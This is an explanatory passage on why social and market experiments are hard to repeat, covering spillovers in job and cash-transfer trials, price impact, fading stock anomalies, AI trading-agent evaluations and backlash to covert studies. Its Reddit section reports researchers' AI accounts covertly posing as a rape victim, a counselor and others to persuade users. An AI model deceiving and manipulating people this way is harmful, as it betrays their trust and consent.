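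Crépon, Duflo and colleagues looked for this kind of interference in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). Private agencies were offering intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent), then chose the individuals at random. The areas with no program let the researchers measure how job seekers fared without competition from people who had been helped, which an ordinary trial cannot do.

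Among people who had no job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than those in the same areas who got no offer. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar people in areas with no program. Compared with people in areas with no program, an offer raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, even the gains over people in the same areas had disappeared after twelve months.

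The evidence of displacement is fairly weak. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level. If coached job seekers were taking jobs from others, the loss should have been larger in areas where the agencies coached more people. Crépon and colleagues could not detect such a pattern, but they may have lacked the statistical power to do so. On average, eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share offered help from 25 to 75 percent affected less than 10 percent of all young job seekers in an area. Losses did seem to be largest in areas with high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, as expected if people were competing for a limited number of jobs.

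*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that covered 653 villages in Kenya and gave one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The money was equivalent to more than 15 percent of the local economy's annual output. Recipients consumed more, households and businesses that got no payment also benefited, and prices hardly rose. Each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50.

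Spillovers can therefore bias an ordinary comparison in either direction. The comparison seems to have exaggerated the effect in France, as in Airbnb's test of guest fees. In Kenya, comparing recipients with their neighbors would have understated the effect, because the neighbors were better off too.

Theory can help predict the direction of the effect. Job counseling creates few jobs by itself, at least in the short run, while a large cash payment creates customers. But the size of the effect depends on the setting. The small rise in prices suggests that Kenyan businesses had room to sell more, and in an economy already at full capacity, the same payments might mostly have raised prices. The money also came from outside the villages. If a government raised it through taxes, taxpayers would have less to spend, so the net effect on the country could be much smaller than the effect on the villages.

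Both teams could measure spillovers because they had hundreds of local economies to compare. This method could not measure an effect that spreads across the whole country, such as a change in the exchange rate or the government's popularity, because the effect would reach the comparison areas too.

### An experiment on fifty states

When a policy affects a whole state or country, researchers soon run out of units. Suppose all 50 US states let a researcher choose 25 of them at random to adopt a new policy. The sample-size rule for A/B tests, n = 16σ²/δ², gives the smallest effect that the researcher could reliably detect:

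δ = 4σ/√25 = 0.8σ

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across states. If it is 1 percentage point for the unemployment rate, the policy would have to change unemployment by 0.8 points for the experiment to detect the effect reliably. A half-point cut in unemployment would be a major success for a government, but the experiment would miss it about 58 percent of the time. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 400 states in each group.

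The researcher could detect smaller effects by using past data. If last year's unemployment rates predict 75 percent of the variation in this year's, removing the predictable part halves the standard deviation, and the smallest detectable effect falls to 0.4 points. Collecting data from more people within each state would help much less, because it would not add any states.

The calculation also assumes that states don't affect one another, although companies move across state lines and legislatures copy each other's laws. Such an experiment is unlikely to happen because legislatures rarely choose policies at random. Researchers usually have to compare states that chose a policy with states that didn't, and the reasons for the choice may also affect the outcome.

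Reforms also affect one another. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, points out that two reforms that each do good alone may do harm together. If a state can adopt or reject each of ten reforms, there are 1,024 possible combinations, so the 50 US states could not try them all at once even if every state cooperated.

It also could not simply try them one after another, because earlier reforms change which later ones are possible. Barrett calls one form of this *lock-in*, in which a reform creates a group that benefits from it and can block further change. In Kenya, for example, the government could not easily return to fixed-term contracts after making 18,000 teachers permanent. A reform can also provoke a *backlash*, in which opponents reverse it or undercut its effects. Barrett argues that societies should still experiment because nobody can identify the ideal set of institutions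 in advance, but that they need to become better at trying reforms, dropping those that fail and learning from the results.

### Averages and single cases

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued against relying too heavily on randomized trials. They stressed that even in a randomized trial, one group may start ahead by chance, as the ministry's schools did in Kenya. They also argued that using a trial's average result elsewhere requires knowing why the program worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new place, and the trial alone may reveal neither.

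Many researchers who run trials accept much of this. J-PAL's *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2019), a set of teaching slides, asks the reader to imagine running a school district and considering a tutoring program that worked elsewhere. It warns against looking only for a trial nearby, because "nowhere is identical to 'here'" and a rigorous trial of the same program in exactly the same place is unlikely to exist. The head of the district could instead check, without running another trial, whether local pupils are struggling for the same reasons and whether the district can find and supervise enough tutors.

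Researchers can also design trials to investigate the problems that critics raise. Bold and colleagues make this point about their own experiment, which randomly varied who ran the program and so tested one reason why results from one setting fail to hold in another. Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the program's scale. In both cases, though, answering the added question required more units than answering the original one. Crépon and colleagues had nearly 12,000 unemployed job seekers but only 235 areas, and could not tell whether displacement grew with the share of people coached.

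Multi-site trials test the same program in several places. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a prominent example in 2015, *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor*. The program gave very poor households an asset such as livestock, along with training and other support. The trial included more than 10,000 households in six countries. A year after the program ended, average consumption was still higher among households offered it than in the control group. Those results give a seventh country good reason to try the program. But the trial provides only six country-level estimates for judging how much the effect varies between countries, however many households took part in each.

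A seventh country could also run its own trial in a few hundred villages before deciding whether to expand the program. If the first trial were inconclusive, it could run another in different villages. Social experiments are repeatable in this sense when there are many similar units and the experimenter wants to know an average. Trials in more villages would do little to show whether the country's parliament will renew the program after the next election, because there is only one parliament and it has not yet faced that decision.

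## Markets that move against the trader and never repeat a day

A parliament may vote on a program once in several years, but a large stock exchange handles millions of orders a day, and anyone with a trading account can add to them. Traders can therefore experiment often, but what they can learn is limited because their own orders move the price, other traders find and use the same patterns, and each trading day happens only once. Trading from an anonymous account does not remove these limits, since none of them depends on anyone knowing who the trader is.

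### How far an order moves the price

Once a large buyer has taken the shares on offer at the current price, the next ones cost more. *Price impact* is the average price movement that follows a trader's own buying or selling. Large investors usually split a big order into many small ones, and researchers have found that the total impact of a split order roughly follows a *square-root law*:

I/σ = c(Q/V)<sup>½</sup>

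Here I is the price impact, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its price change over a day), Q is the number of shares in the whole order, V is the number of shares traded in a day, and c is a constant near 1.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Earlier studies had mostly relied on data from particular hedge funds. The exchange's records let them link orders from the same trading desk and treat an unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, as one large order. They estimated the exponent separately for each heavily traded stock, treating the periods before and after a 2015 trading-system upgrade as separate cases. Across 2,299 cases, the exponent averaged 0.489 and c averaged 0.842.

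The estimated exponents varied a little, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices with an exponent of exactly ½, using the same amount of data, the estimates again averaged 0.489 and varied almost as much, so most of the variation probably comes from limited data. The exponent also averaged close to ½ across 1,293 individual trading desks, despite their different strategies.

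The table applies the law to a stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent, using the average c from Tokyo.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Price impact | Average extra cost per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.53% | 0.36% |
| 25% | 0.84% | 0.56% |

An order 100 times larger moves the price 10 times as far, because the square root of 100 is 10. Going from 0.25 percent of daily volume to 25 percent, for example, raises the impact from 0.084 percent to 0.84 percent. The last column is two-thirds of the impact, because the trader buys the first shares before the price has moved much. (This assumes that the price follows the same curve while the trader is still buying.)

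Price impact can make a strategy fail at a larger size even if the small trial gave the right answer. Suppose a trader correctly expects a stock to rise 0.3 percent for reasons unrelated to the trader's own order. Ignoring fees and the cost of selling again, the profit as a share of the amount invested is

0.3% − ⅔cσ(Q/V)<sup>½</sup>

On a trade of 1 percent of daily volume, the trader keeps 0.19 percent. Total profit is highest at about 3 percent of volume and falls to zero at about 7 percent. At 10 percent, the trader loses money even though the prediction is correct.

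The law that an order's price impact grows with the square root of its size seems to be very stable, and few reactions in social life are as predictable. A trader who has never placed a large order can estimate its cost from other people's past orders instead of learning it by losing money. But Sato and Kanazawa studied only one exchange, and their result is an average over orders that traders chose to place, some of them perhaps in response to news that was already moving the price. They also note that for small orders, impact is expected to grow in direct proportion to size.

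A trader would struggle to discover the law from small trials alone. An order for 1 percent of daily volume moves the price by 0.17 percent, but the price typically moves by 2 percent in a day anyway. By the standard for A/B tests, a trader who compared only the day's opening and closing prices would need about 1,100 such orders to detect the impact reliably. At 25 percent of volume, about 44 orders would be enough, but each would cost far more.

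### Patterns that fade as traders find them

Even a trader who keeps orders small has to compete with others who have noticed the same pattern. The best evidence about this competition comes from published research on the stock market. Between 1973 and 2016, leading finance journals reported more than 200 company characteristics that seemed to predict which shares would do best. To test one of these predictors, researchers typically buy the shares it ranks highest and *sell short* those it ranks lowest, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The return on this *long-short portfolio* depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' returns, because market-wide rises and falls largely cancel out.

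McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors of stock returns beyond the data in which researchers had first found them. Portfolios based on these predictors gained an average of 0.58 percent a month in the original data. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of those data and publication, a gap of nearly five years on average, and 58 percent lower after publication.

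If the predictors were only chance patterns found by searching through enough data, returns should have fallen as soon as the original data ended, and publication should have made no further difference. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent fall before publication as the most that chance could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares the predictors ranked low. Returns also held up better where shares were risky or expensive to trade, and where competitors would therefore have been slowest to act.

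Later researchers questioned whether publication causes predictors of stock returns to weaken. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios, without any economic theory, for ones that predicted returns in the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53 percent of their original returns and those found by the search kept 51 percent. Because both groups weakened by about the same amount, publication may not have caused the decline. But the search also found many of the same themes as the journals, such as companies that issue new shares, so investors trading on published research could have affected both groups.

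Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, examined what predicted which of 72 published strategies would fade most. Newer strategies faded more, and the year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation. Signs that the original researchers had fitted their strategy too closely to past data, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few stocks, explained another 15 percent. Measures of how easily other investors could copy the strategy added almost nothing. The effect of the year could still reflect either cause, since later researchers may have searched harder for patterns and later investors may have copied published strategies faster.

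The slow decline in returns suggests that some of the patterns were real but weakened over time, and that not all of them were due to chance. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that average returns were down about 25 percent three years after the original data ended, 40 percent after five years and 50 percent after ten. If the patterns had all been due to chance, the returns would have vanished within months of the end of the data.

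*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) examined 241 predictors of returns in 39 stock markets. In the United States, returns from trading on them fell 62 percent after publication, close to the earlier estimate, but none of the other 38 countries showed a reliable decline. Jacobs and Müller argue that chance patterns from American data should not have worked abroad in later years, yet returns there were about two-thirds of the original American ones. They conclude that most of the patterns were real, and that competition reduced the returns in the United States while barriers to trading preserved them elsewhere. How quickly a pattern fades may therefore depend on who can trade on it as well as who knows about it.

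Little is now left of the published patterns in larger American stocks. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) calculated the median monthly return of about 200 predictors, before trading costs. Their "larger stocks" are roughly the 3,000 biggest companies.

| Period | All stocks | Larger stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

The best predictor in larger stocks after 2005 returned 0.66 percent a month, but with so many predictors, one was bound to look good by luck. Chen and Welch estimated that only about 8 percent of the spread between predictors reflected real differences, so the best one's likely true return was less than a tenth of that figure. They believe most of the patterns were genuine and that investors "traded away" the profits, helped by cheaper, faster electronic trading and the published research. Their results cover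 the standard published strategies and leave open whether private data or machine-learning combinations still work.

Even so, returns usually took years to decline, so an experimenter who finds a new pattern and keeps it secret may have time to test it repeatedly and profit from it, especially in small stocks or in markets that are hard to enter. The evidence gives more reason to doubt published strategies, most of which are in the training data of language models.

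### Backtests, paper trading and real money

A *backtest* simulates a trading strategy on past market data, which lets a trader test the strategy without affecting prices or alerting competitors. The trader can rerun it as often as they like, but only on days that have already happened. *Paper trading* uses simulated money on current market data, so neither the trader nor the software has access to later prices. *Live trading* uses real orders and real money. Paper and live trading both happen in real time, so a trader cannot go back and repeat a day in either.

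Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, took AI trading methods through all three stages on a cryptocurrency exchange. They first backtested 32 methods on 2025 prices. Of these, 24 were machine-learning models that predicted returns from past prices and trading volumes. The other eight were large language models, agents built on such models, and trading rules trained by simulated reward. Although Bitcoin fell by 7.6 percent that year, 23 of the 24 machine-learning models made money in the backtest, while none of the other eight methods did.

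From June to September 2026, the researchers paper traded 14 methods that had done best within their categories. The median return of the eight machine-learning models fell from 36.0 percent in the backtest to −9.8 percent, and only two of them made money. The median of the other six methods rose from −29.9 percent to 13.2 percent. Bitcoin gained about 30 percent over the same months.

This reversal was partly predictable, because the researchers had picked the machine-learning models for their high returns in 2025, and some of those returns were probably luck. Market conditions had also changed. Yu and colleagues later backtested the same 14 methods again, using the summer's prices and assuming that every order was filled as planned. In these backtests, the eight machine-learning models had a median return of about −17 percent, even lower than in paper trading, so they would have done badly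 that summer even without the practical problems of placing orders.

The researchers then traded real money with the four methods that had done best in paper trading up to late August. Three were machine-learning models (LSTM, TRA and XGBoost) and the fourth was the language model Qwen. The table shows their results over the same four weeks in each kind of test.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
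|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| XGBoost | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The median return with real money was −0.56 percent, while Bitcoin gained 11.63 percent. Four methods over four weeks are very little evidence. At Bitcoin's volatility at the time, its four-week return typically varies by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so this gain could easily have been a loss.

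The table also provides little evidence that other traders retaliated. All four methods also did worse than Bitcoin in the backtest, where other traders could not respond. Three of the four did worse with real money than in paper trading, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Execution may explain some of that difference, since the gap between intended and actual prices was about six times as large in live trading. But in the longer paper-trading test, the methods with the largest delays and price gaps did not have the largest differences between paper and backtest results.

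Backtests rely on an assumption about how orders are filled, and that assumption can affect which trading method seems best. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 methods on identical artificial price histories, first with immediate fills at the closing price and then with delays and costs. Xue ranked the methods each time by *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by how much the return varies. Agreement between the two rankings (1 means identical, 0 means no relationship) was 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile ones. These figures came from a short test with two assets, and their uncertainty was large. In a similar comparison with ten assets, agreement in volatile markets was 0.85.

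### Agents that may remember the test

A live trading day can't be rerun to see how the same agent would have done with slightly different luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used a backtest, which can be rerun, to measure how much luck affects results. Six language models traded 56 large American stocks in simulations of three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026. The simulation charged each order an impact cost based on the square root of its share of daily volume.

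Wang separated the agents' returns into two parts. The first came from holding stocks that tend to rise and fall with the whole market or with broad groups, such as fast-growing companies. The rest, called *alpha*, could reflect skill at choosing stocks. In 91 runs, no agent had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is a weak test because an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 percent a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent, which leaves little room for useful skill on average.

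Two runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. An experimenter who tried each model once in a live market would therefore have learned little about which was better. The agents' individual trades did about as well as buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day.

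Replaying old markets poses an additional problem when the trader is a language model, because its training data may describe what happened. Wang asked one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship) and gave the correct direction 75 percent of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

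A drop of this kind doesn't prove memory by itself, because markets before and after a model's training cutoff also differ in other ways (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*). Here, though, the model had no prices to reason from, so memory is the most likely explanation for its accuracy about 2022. That memory did not seem to help the model trade. Hiding the companies' names and the dates made its forecasts no worse, and agents that saw the real names mostly just held more stock.

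News can leak into a backtest too. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07 percent when it used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price. Many companies announce their results after the market closes, so the first version was in effect trading on news that had not yet come out.

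Such errors may affect much of the research on AI traders. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's possible memory of the period, the choice of assets, trading costs, or the selection of the best-performing settings. The review assessed what the studies reported, so it does not show that the results were wrong.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported more success in *When Agents Trade*. They ran four kinds of agent with five language models on live prices for two months, and concluded that such agents can trade profitably and often beat holding the asset. Because the prices were live, the models could not have memorized the test period, which is an important advantage over a backtest. One agent gained 39.7 percent trading the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which rose 18.6 percent, and 23.7 percent trading shares in the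 drug company BioMarin, which fell.

The same agent lost 29.2 percent on Tesla while Tesla's shares rose 46.9 percent. The best agent on Tesla gained 40.8 percent, less than it would have made by holding the shares, but with smaller losses along the way. The test covered only four assets, the portfolios were simulated, and the formula for returns did not subtract trading costs. With so many combinations of agent and model, a few would probably have done well by luck. Some agents made simulated profits over those two months, but the results are too few to show that the same agents would do so again.

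Neither study shows what the best AI systems can do. Qian and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Wang used models ranging from a very small one to mid-sized commercial ones. A more capable model, or one with private data, might find patterns that these agents missed, but it would still need enough trading days to tell a real pattern from chance.

### What small trades show about large ones

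Despite these problems, researchers can run experiments on markets that they could not run on a ministry. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days and assumed that an agent's trades in heavily traded assets would hardly affect prices. This is reasonable for small accounts. Suppose investors trade $1 billion of a stock each day and its daily volatility is 2 percent. By the square-root law, the price impact of a $10,000 order would cost the trader about 36 cents. The true figure is probably lower, because the law overstates the impact of very small orders. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices would usually cost more than the price impact.

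A trader can use such orders to learn within a day how quickly an exchange fills them and at what price. Patterns that recur often are also fairly quick to test. If a pattern earns 0.05 percent per trade after costs, and individual results typically vary by 1 percent, about 3,100 independent trades are enough to detect it reliably. A program that makes 100 such trades a day would reach that number in about six weeks. The premise that trial and error is quick and inexpensive is nearly correct for both kinds of test.

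Slower strategies take much longer to judge. Reliably detecting a strategy's average return takes about 7.8 years divided by the square of its annual Sharpe ratio. A ratio of 1, which would please many investors, requires nearly eight years of data, and a ratio of 2 requires two. Spending more money does not shorten the wait. Buying more stocks helps only to a limited extent, because stocks tend to move together. If the correlation between each pair of stocks is 0.2, the average return on 1,000 stocks is about as noisy as the average on five unrelated ones. Traders can reduce this problem by selling some stocks short, as researchers do when they study published predictors.

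Small trades are also a poor guide to what will happen when a trader acts on a much larger scale. The square-root law solves much of this problem for ordinary large orders, because other traders have placed thousands of orders of that size and there are records of what followed. There are no such records for a purchase many times larger than any before it, or for a sale during a new kind of crisis. The reaction may come from investors who took no part in the small trials. If prices fall far enough, people who have invested borrowed money may have to sell too, as British pension funds did after the government's mini-budget of September 2022, and their sales push prices down further. A thousand $10,000 trades on quiet days would not show how far prices have to fall before those investors start selling.

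## Organizations and publics that discover they are being tested

People who discover that someone has been testing them usually want to know who did it, and their response depends largely on the answer. A share price, by contrast, moves the same way whoever places the order. In the fullest cases, people notice or hear about the trial, trace it to a person or group, punish those responsible, and change their own rules. They may then be wary of anything similar, including messages from people who had nothing to do with the trial. Few cases go through all of these steps, but each step makes the trial harder to repeat.

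### AI-written arguments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue there without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. In some versions of the experiment, the AI tailored its arguments to the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from earlier posts.

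The trial seemed to go smoothly for four months. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes a draft in which the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This gives some support to the idea that the internet is a good place to practise on strangers. But even 1,500 comments are enough to compare only fairly different approaches. If the researchers divided them equally among three versions, and about 15 percent of comments changed someone's mind, they could reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more, according to the sample-size rule for A/B tests.

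The researchers themselves revealed the experiment when they wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, as part of the procedure their university had approved. The moderators complained to the university and told users on April 26. Their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), describes comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the archived comments claimed a personal identity or experience.

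The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After the announcement, Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers apologized, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee had advised them beforehand to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. It later promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments.

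Reddit also improved its tools for detecting fake accounts. In 2026 it began asking accounts that seemed automated to prove a human was using them, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. That policy targeted bots in general and may have had little to do with Zurich.

The researchers could not have openly repeated the experiment on the same forum, because the moderators said they would have refused permission and the users now knew what had happened. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Someone who suspects that a machine wrote a moving personal story may respond to it differently, though it is unclear how many users became more suspicious.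 Other forums had users who had not been in the trial, but many of them would have read about it.

A study with volunteers remained possible, since the moderators still help researchers who ask first. But volunteers who know they may be arguing with an AI could be harder to persuade, so the study would not measure quite the same thing. Outsiders cannot fully analyze the original experiment either, because, as Jaidka and Ahmed note, the public archive does not record which version of the AI wrote each comment.

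### Deliberate bugs in Linux patches

Developers who want to change the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, submit *patches* for other developers to review. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to submit four patches meant to contain bugs, to see whether reviewers would catch them. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers botched one of the bugs, so that patch was valid. Reviewers rejected the other three, though not always because of the bugs.

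Three rejections are too few to show how often such patches would get through. Even if reviewers accepted 63 percent of them, they would reject three in a row about 5 percent of the time. To be similarly confident that reviewers accepted fewer than 10 percent, the researchers would have needed 29 straight rejections. The developers' reaction to four patches suggests they would not have tolerated 29.

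That reaction took months. The researchers publicized their paper in November 2020, and other academics soon complained to the conference that planned to present it. In April 2021, more faulty patches arrived from the university. "What am I supposed to think of such a thing?" asked Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, in an email quoted in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*. He reminded the senders that their group had admitted to submitting bad code on purpose, and he banned the whole university from contributing.

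But the new patches were honest attempts to fix bugs. Machek pointed out on the kernel developers' mailing list that the deception had taken place in 2020, with none in 2021. Kroah-Hartman had meanwhile posted 190 patches to undo the university's earlier work, and developers had to check which of its contributions were sound. They re-examined 435 and kept most of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The small trial thus largely burdened people who had not taken part in it, including the researchers' colleagues, whose honest work was now under suspicion.

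The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the kernel, asked the university to ensure that people normally consented to future experiments on them. Its advisory board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them. Relations then improved. In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021) thanked the university for its earlier bug fixes and described plans to mentor its researchers.

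The incident led to a more lasting change in the Linux kernel community's rules for researchers, which Kroah-Hartman, Corbet and colleagues (2022) presented in *Documentation/process: Add Researcher Guidelines*. The guidelines let anyone study public code and messages, but require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. Corbet and Williams (2023) later added a section discouraging even ordinary surveys, arguing that they distract developers and produce little useful data. An experimenter who followed these rules could repeat the Minnesota study only with reviewers who had agreed to take part, and those reviewers would probably look harder than usual for planted bugs.

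### Emails that looked like legal threats

A study can alarm people without planting anything harmful. In December 2021, researchers from Princeton University and Radboud University emailed websites to ask how they handled people's requests to see their personal data, a right under European and Californian privacy law. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the emails did not mention Princeton or research, and that their wording made some recipients fear an investigation or a lawsuit. At least one version, however, Princeton University's *Questions About Privacy Practices for Princeton University Research* (2021), identified the senders.

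Recipients discussed the emails on mailing lists and complained to the researchers. On December 18 the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologized on the study's website and told recipients to disregard the messages. By December 21, according to Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*, the team had also announced on the site that it would send no more emails and would delete its data. The researchers ended the study voluntarily, before anyone had imposed a ban.

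The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the episode might have made it harder for ordinary people to use their rights. For example, if websites became suspicious of emails that cited privacy law, they might have hesitated over genuine requests too.

The emails may also have changed what the researchers were trying to measure. A small website with no procedure for data requests might have written one after receiving what looked like a legal demand. Its answer would then have described a procedure that the study had caused. Asking the same website again would not have shown how it handled requests before the first email.

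Even so, this study would have been easier to repeat than the Linux experiment. There are many websites, and most of their operators had probably never heard of the study, so the researchers could have written to a new sample under their own names. But they would then have learned how operators answer academics, which may differ from how operators answer customers.

### How volume alone can close a channel

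People may also cut off access without suspecting an experiment, because too many messages arrive. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, rely on outsiders to report security flaws. From April 2019 they ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people for valid reports, with help from the company HackerOne. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. He explained in his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that he wanted to discourage bad reports. Most of the AI-generated reports were nonsense, and the team spent a lot of time disproving them.

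This was not an experiment, and it didn't matter whether the reports came from one sender or hundreds. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for reports and needs two hours to check each one, so it can answer 10 a week. If 40 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 30 a week and senders wait longer for replies. A program that can write a report in a second then gets feedback no faster than a person who takes a day. The team could raise the limit by using AI to filter reports, but the filter would have to recognize the few that mattered.

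The developers stopped paying for reports but still welcomed valid ones, and for a while they took them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stenberg soon decided that the move to GitHub was a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne in *curl security moves again* (2026), but he did not bring back the bounty.

The developers did not reject AI itself. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In May 2026 his team examined five findings from an Anthropic model and confirmed one as a security flaw. People could still report real findings, but the project no longer paid for them because of reports that other people had sent.

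### Experiments that continued

An outcry does not always stop an experimenter. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, describes how Facebook altered what nearly 690,000 users saw for a week in 2012. Some saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to affect users' moods without asking them, and the journal published a statement of concern about consent.

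Facebook tightened its internal reviews later that year, but it and other companies kept experimenting. A few weeks after the outcry, the dating site OkCupid announced that it had told some badly matched users that they were good matches. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analyzed experiments that LinkedIn had run on more than 20 million people over five years.

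Public anger is a much greater obstacle for outsiders who need continued access to a platform than for the platform's owner. Facebook's users could protest or leave, but they could not ban the company from its own site, whereas Reddit could shut down the Zurich researchers' accounts at once.

Some outsiders have still repeated their experiments many times. For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?* (2011), Butler and Broockman emailed more than 4,800 US state legislators to ask for help registering to vote, randomly varying whether the sender's name suggested a Black or a white constituent. Other political scientists ran similar studies, and by 2017 there were enough for Mia Costa to combine their results in *How Responsive Are Political Elites?* Most of these studies caused no public dispute, and later researchers still got replies.

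Political scientists nevertheless worry about using up officials' goodwill. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, so large studies keep returning to the same offices. Staff who learn that some of their mail is fake may handle all of it less carefully, which would hurt real constituents as well as researchers. Officials may also behave differently if they expect scrutiny. In *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (2020), Landgrave found less discrimination by legislative offices that believed their behavior would become public. Replying to a constituent is also routine, so the success of these studies is weak evidence about trials aimed at formal decisions, such as whether to grant a license.

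### Whether people object to the experiment or to its contents

People may object to a trial even when they don't object to what it does to them, which would make harmless trials harder to repeat. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence of this from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director could print it on their badges, hang it on the wall, or randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which works better. Participants often considered the test inappropriate, although other participants considered either method acceptable for everyone.

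Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* that averaging alone could produce this result. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both methods average 4. If each participant gives the experiment the same rating as the method they like less, the experiment averages 3 and looks unpopular, although nobody objects to experimenting. *Critical Condition* (2020), by the same three researchers, found in six studies of corporate experiments that people did not dislike an experiment more than its worst part.

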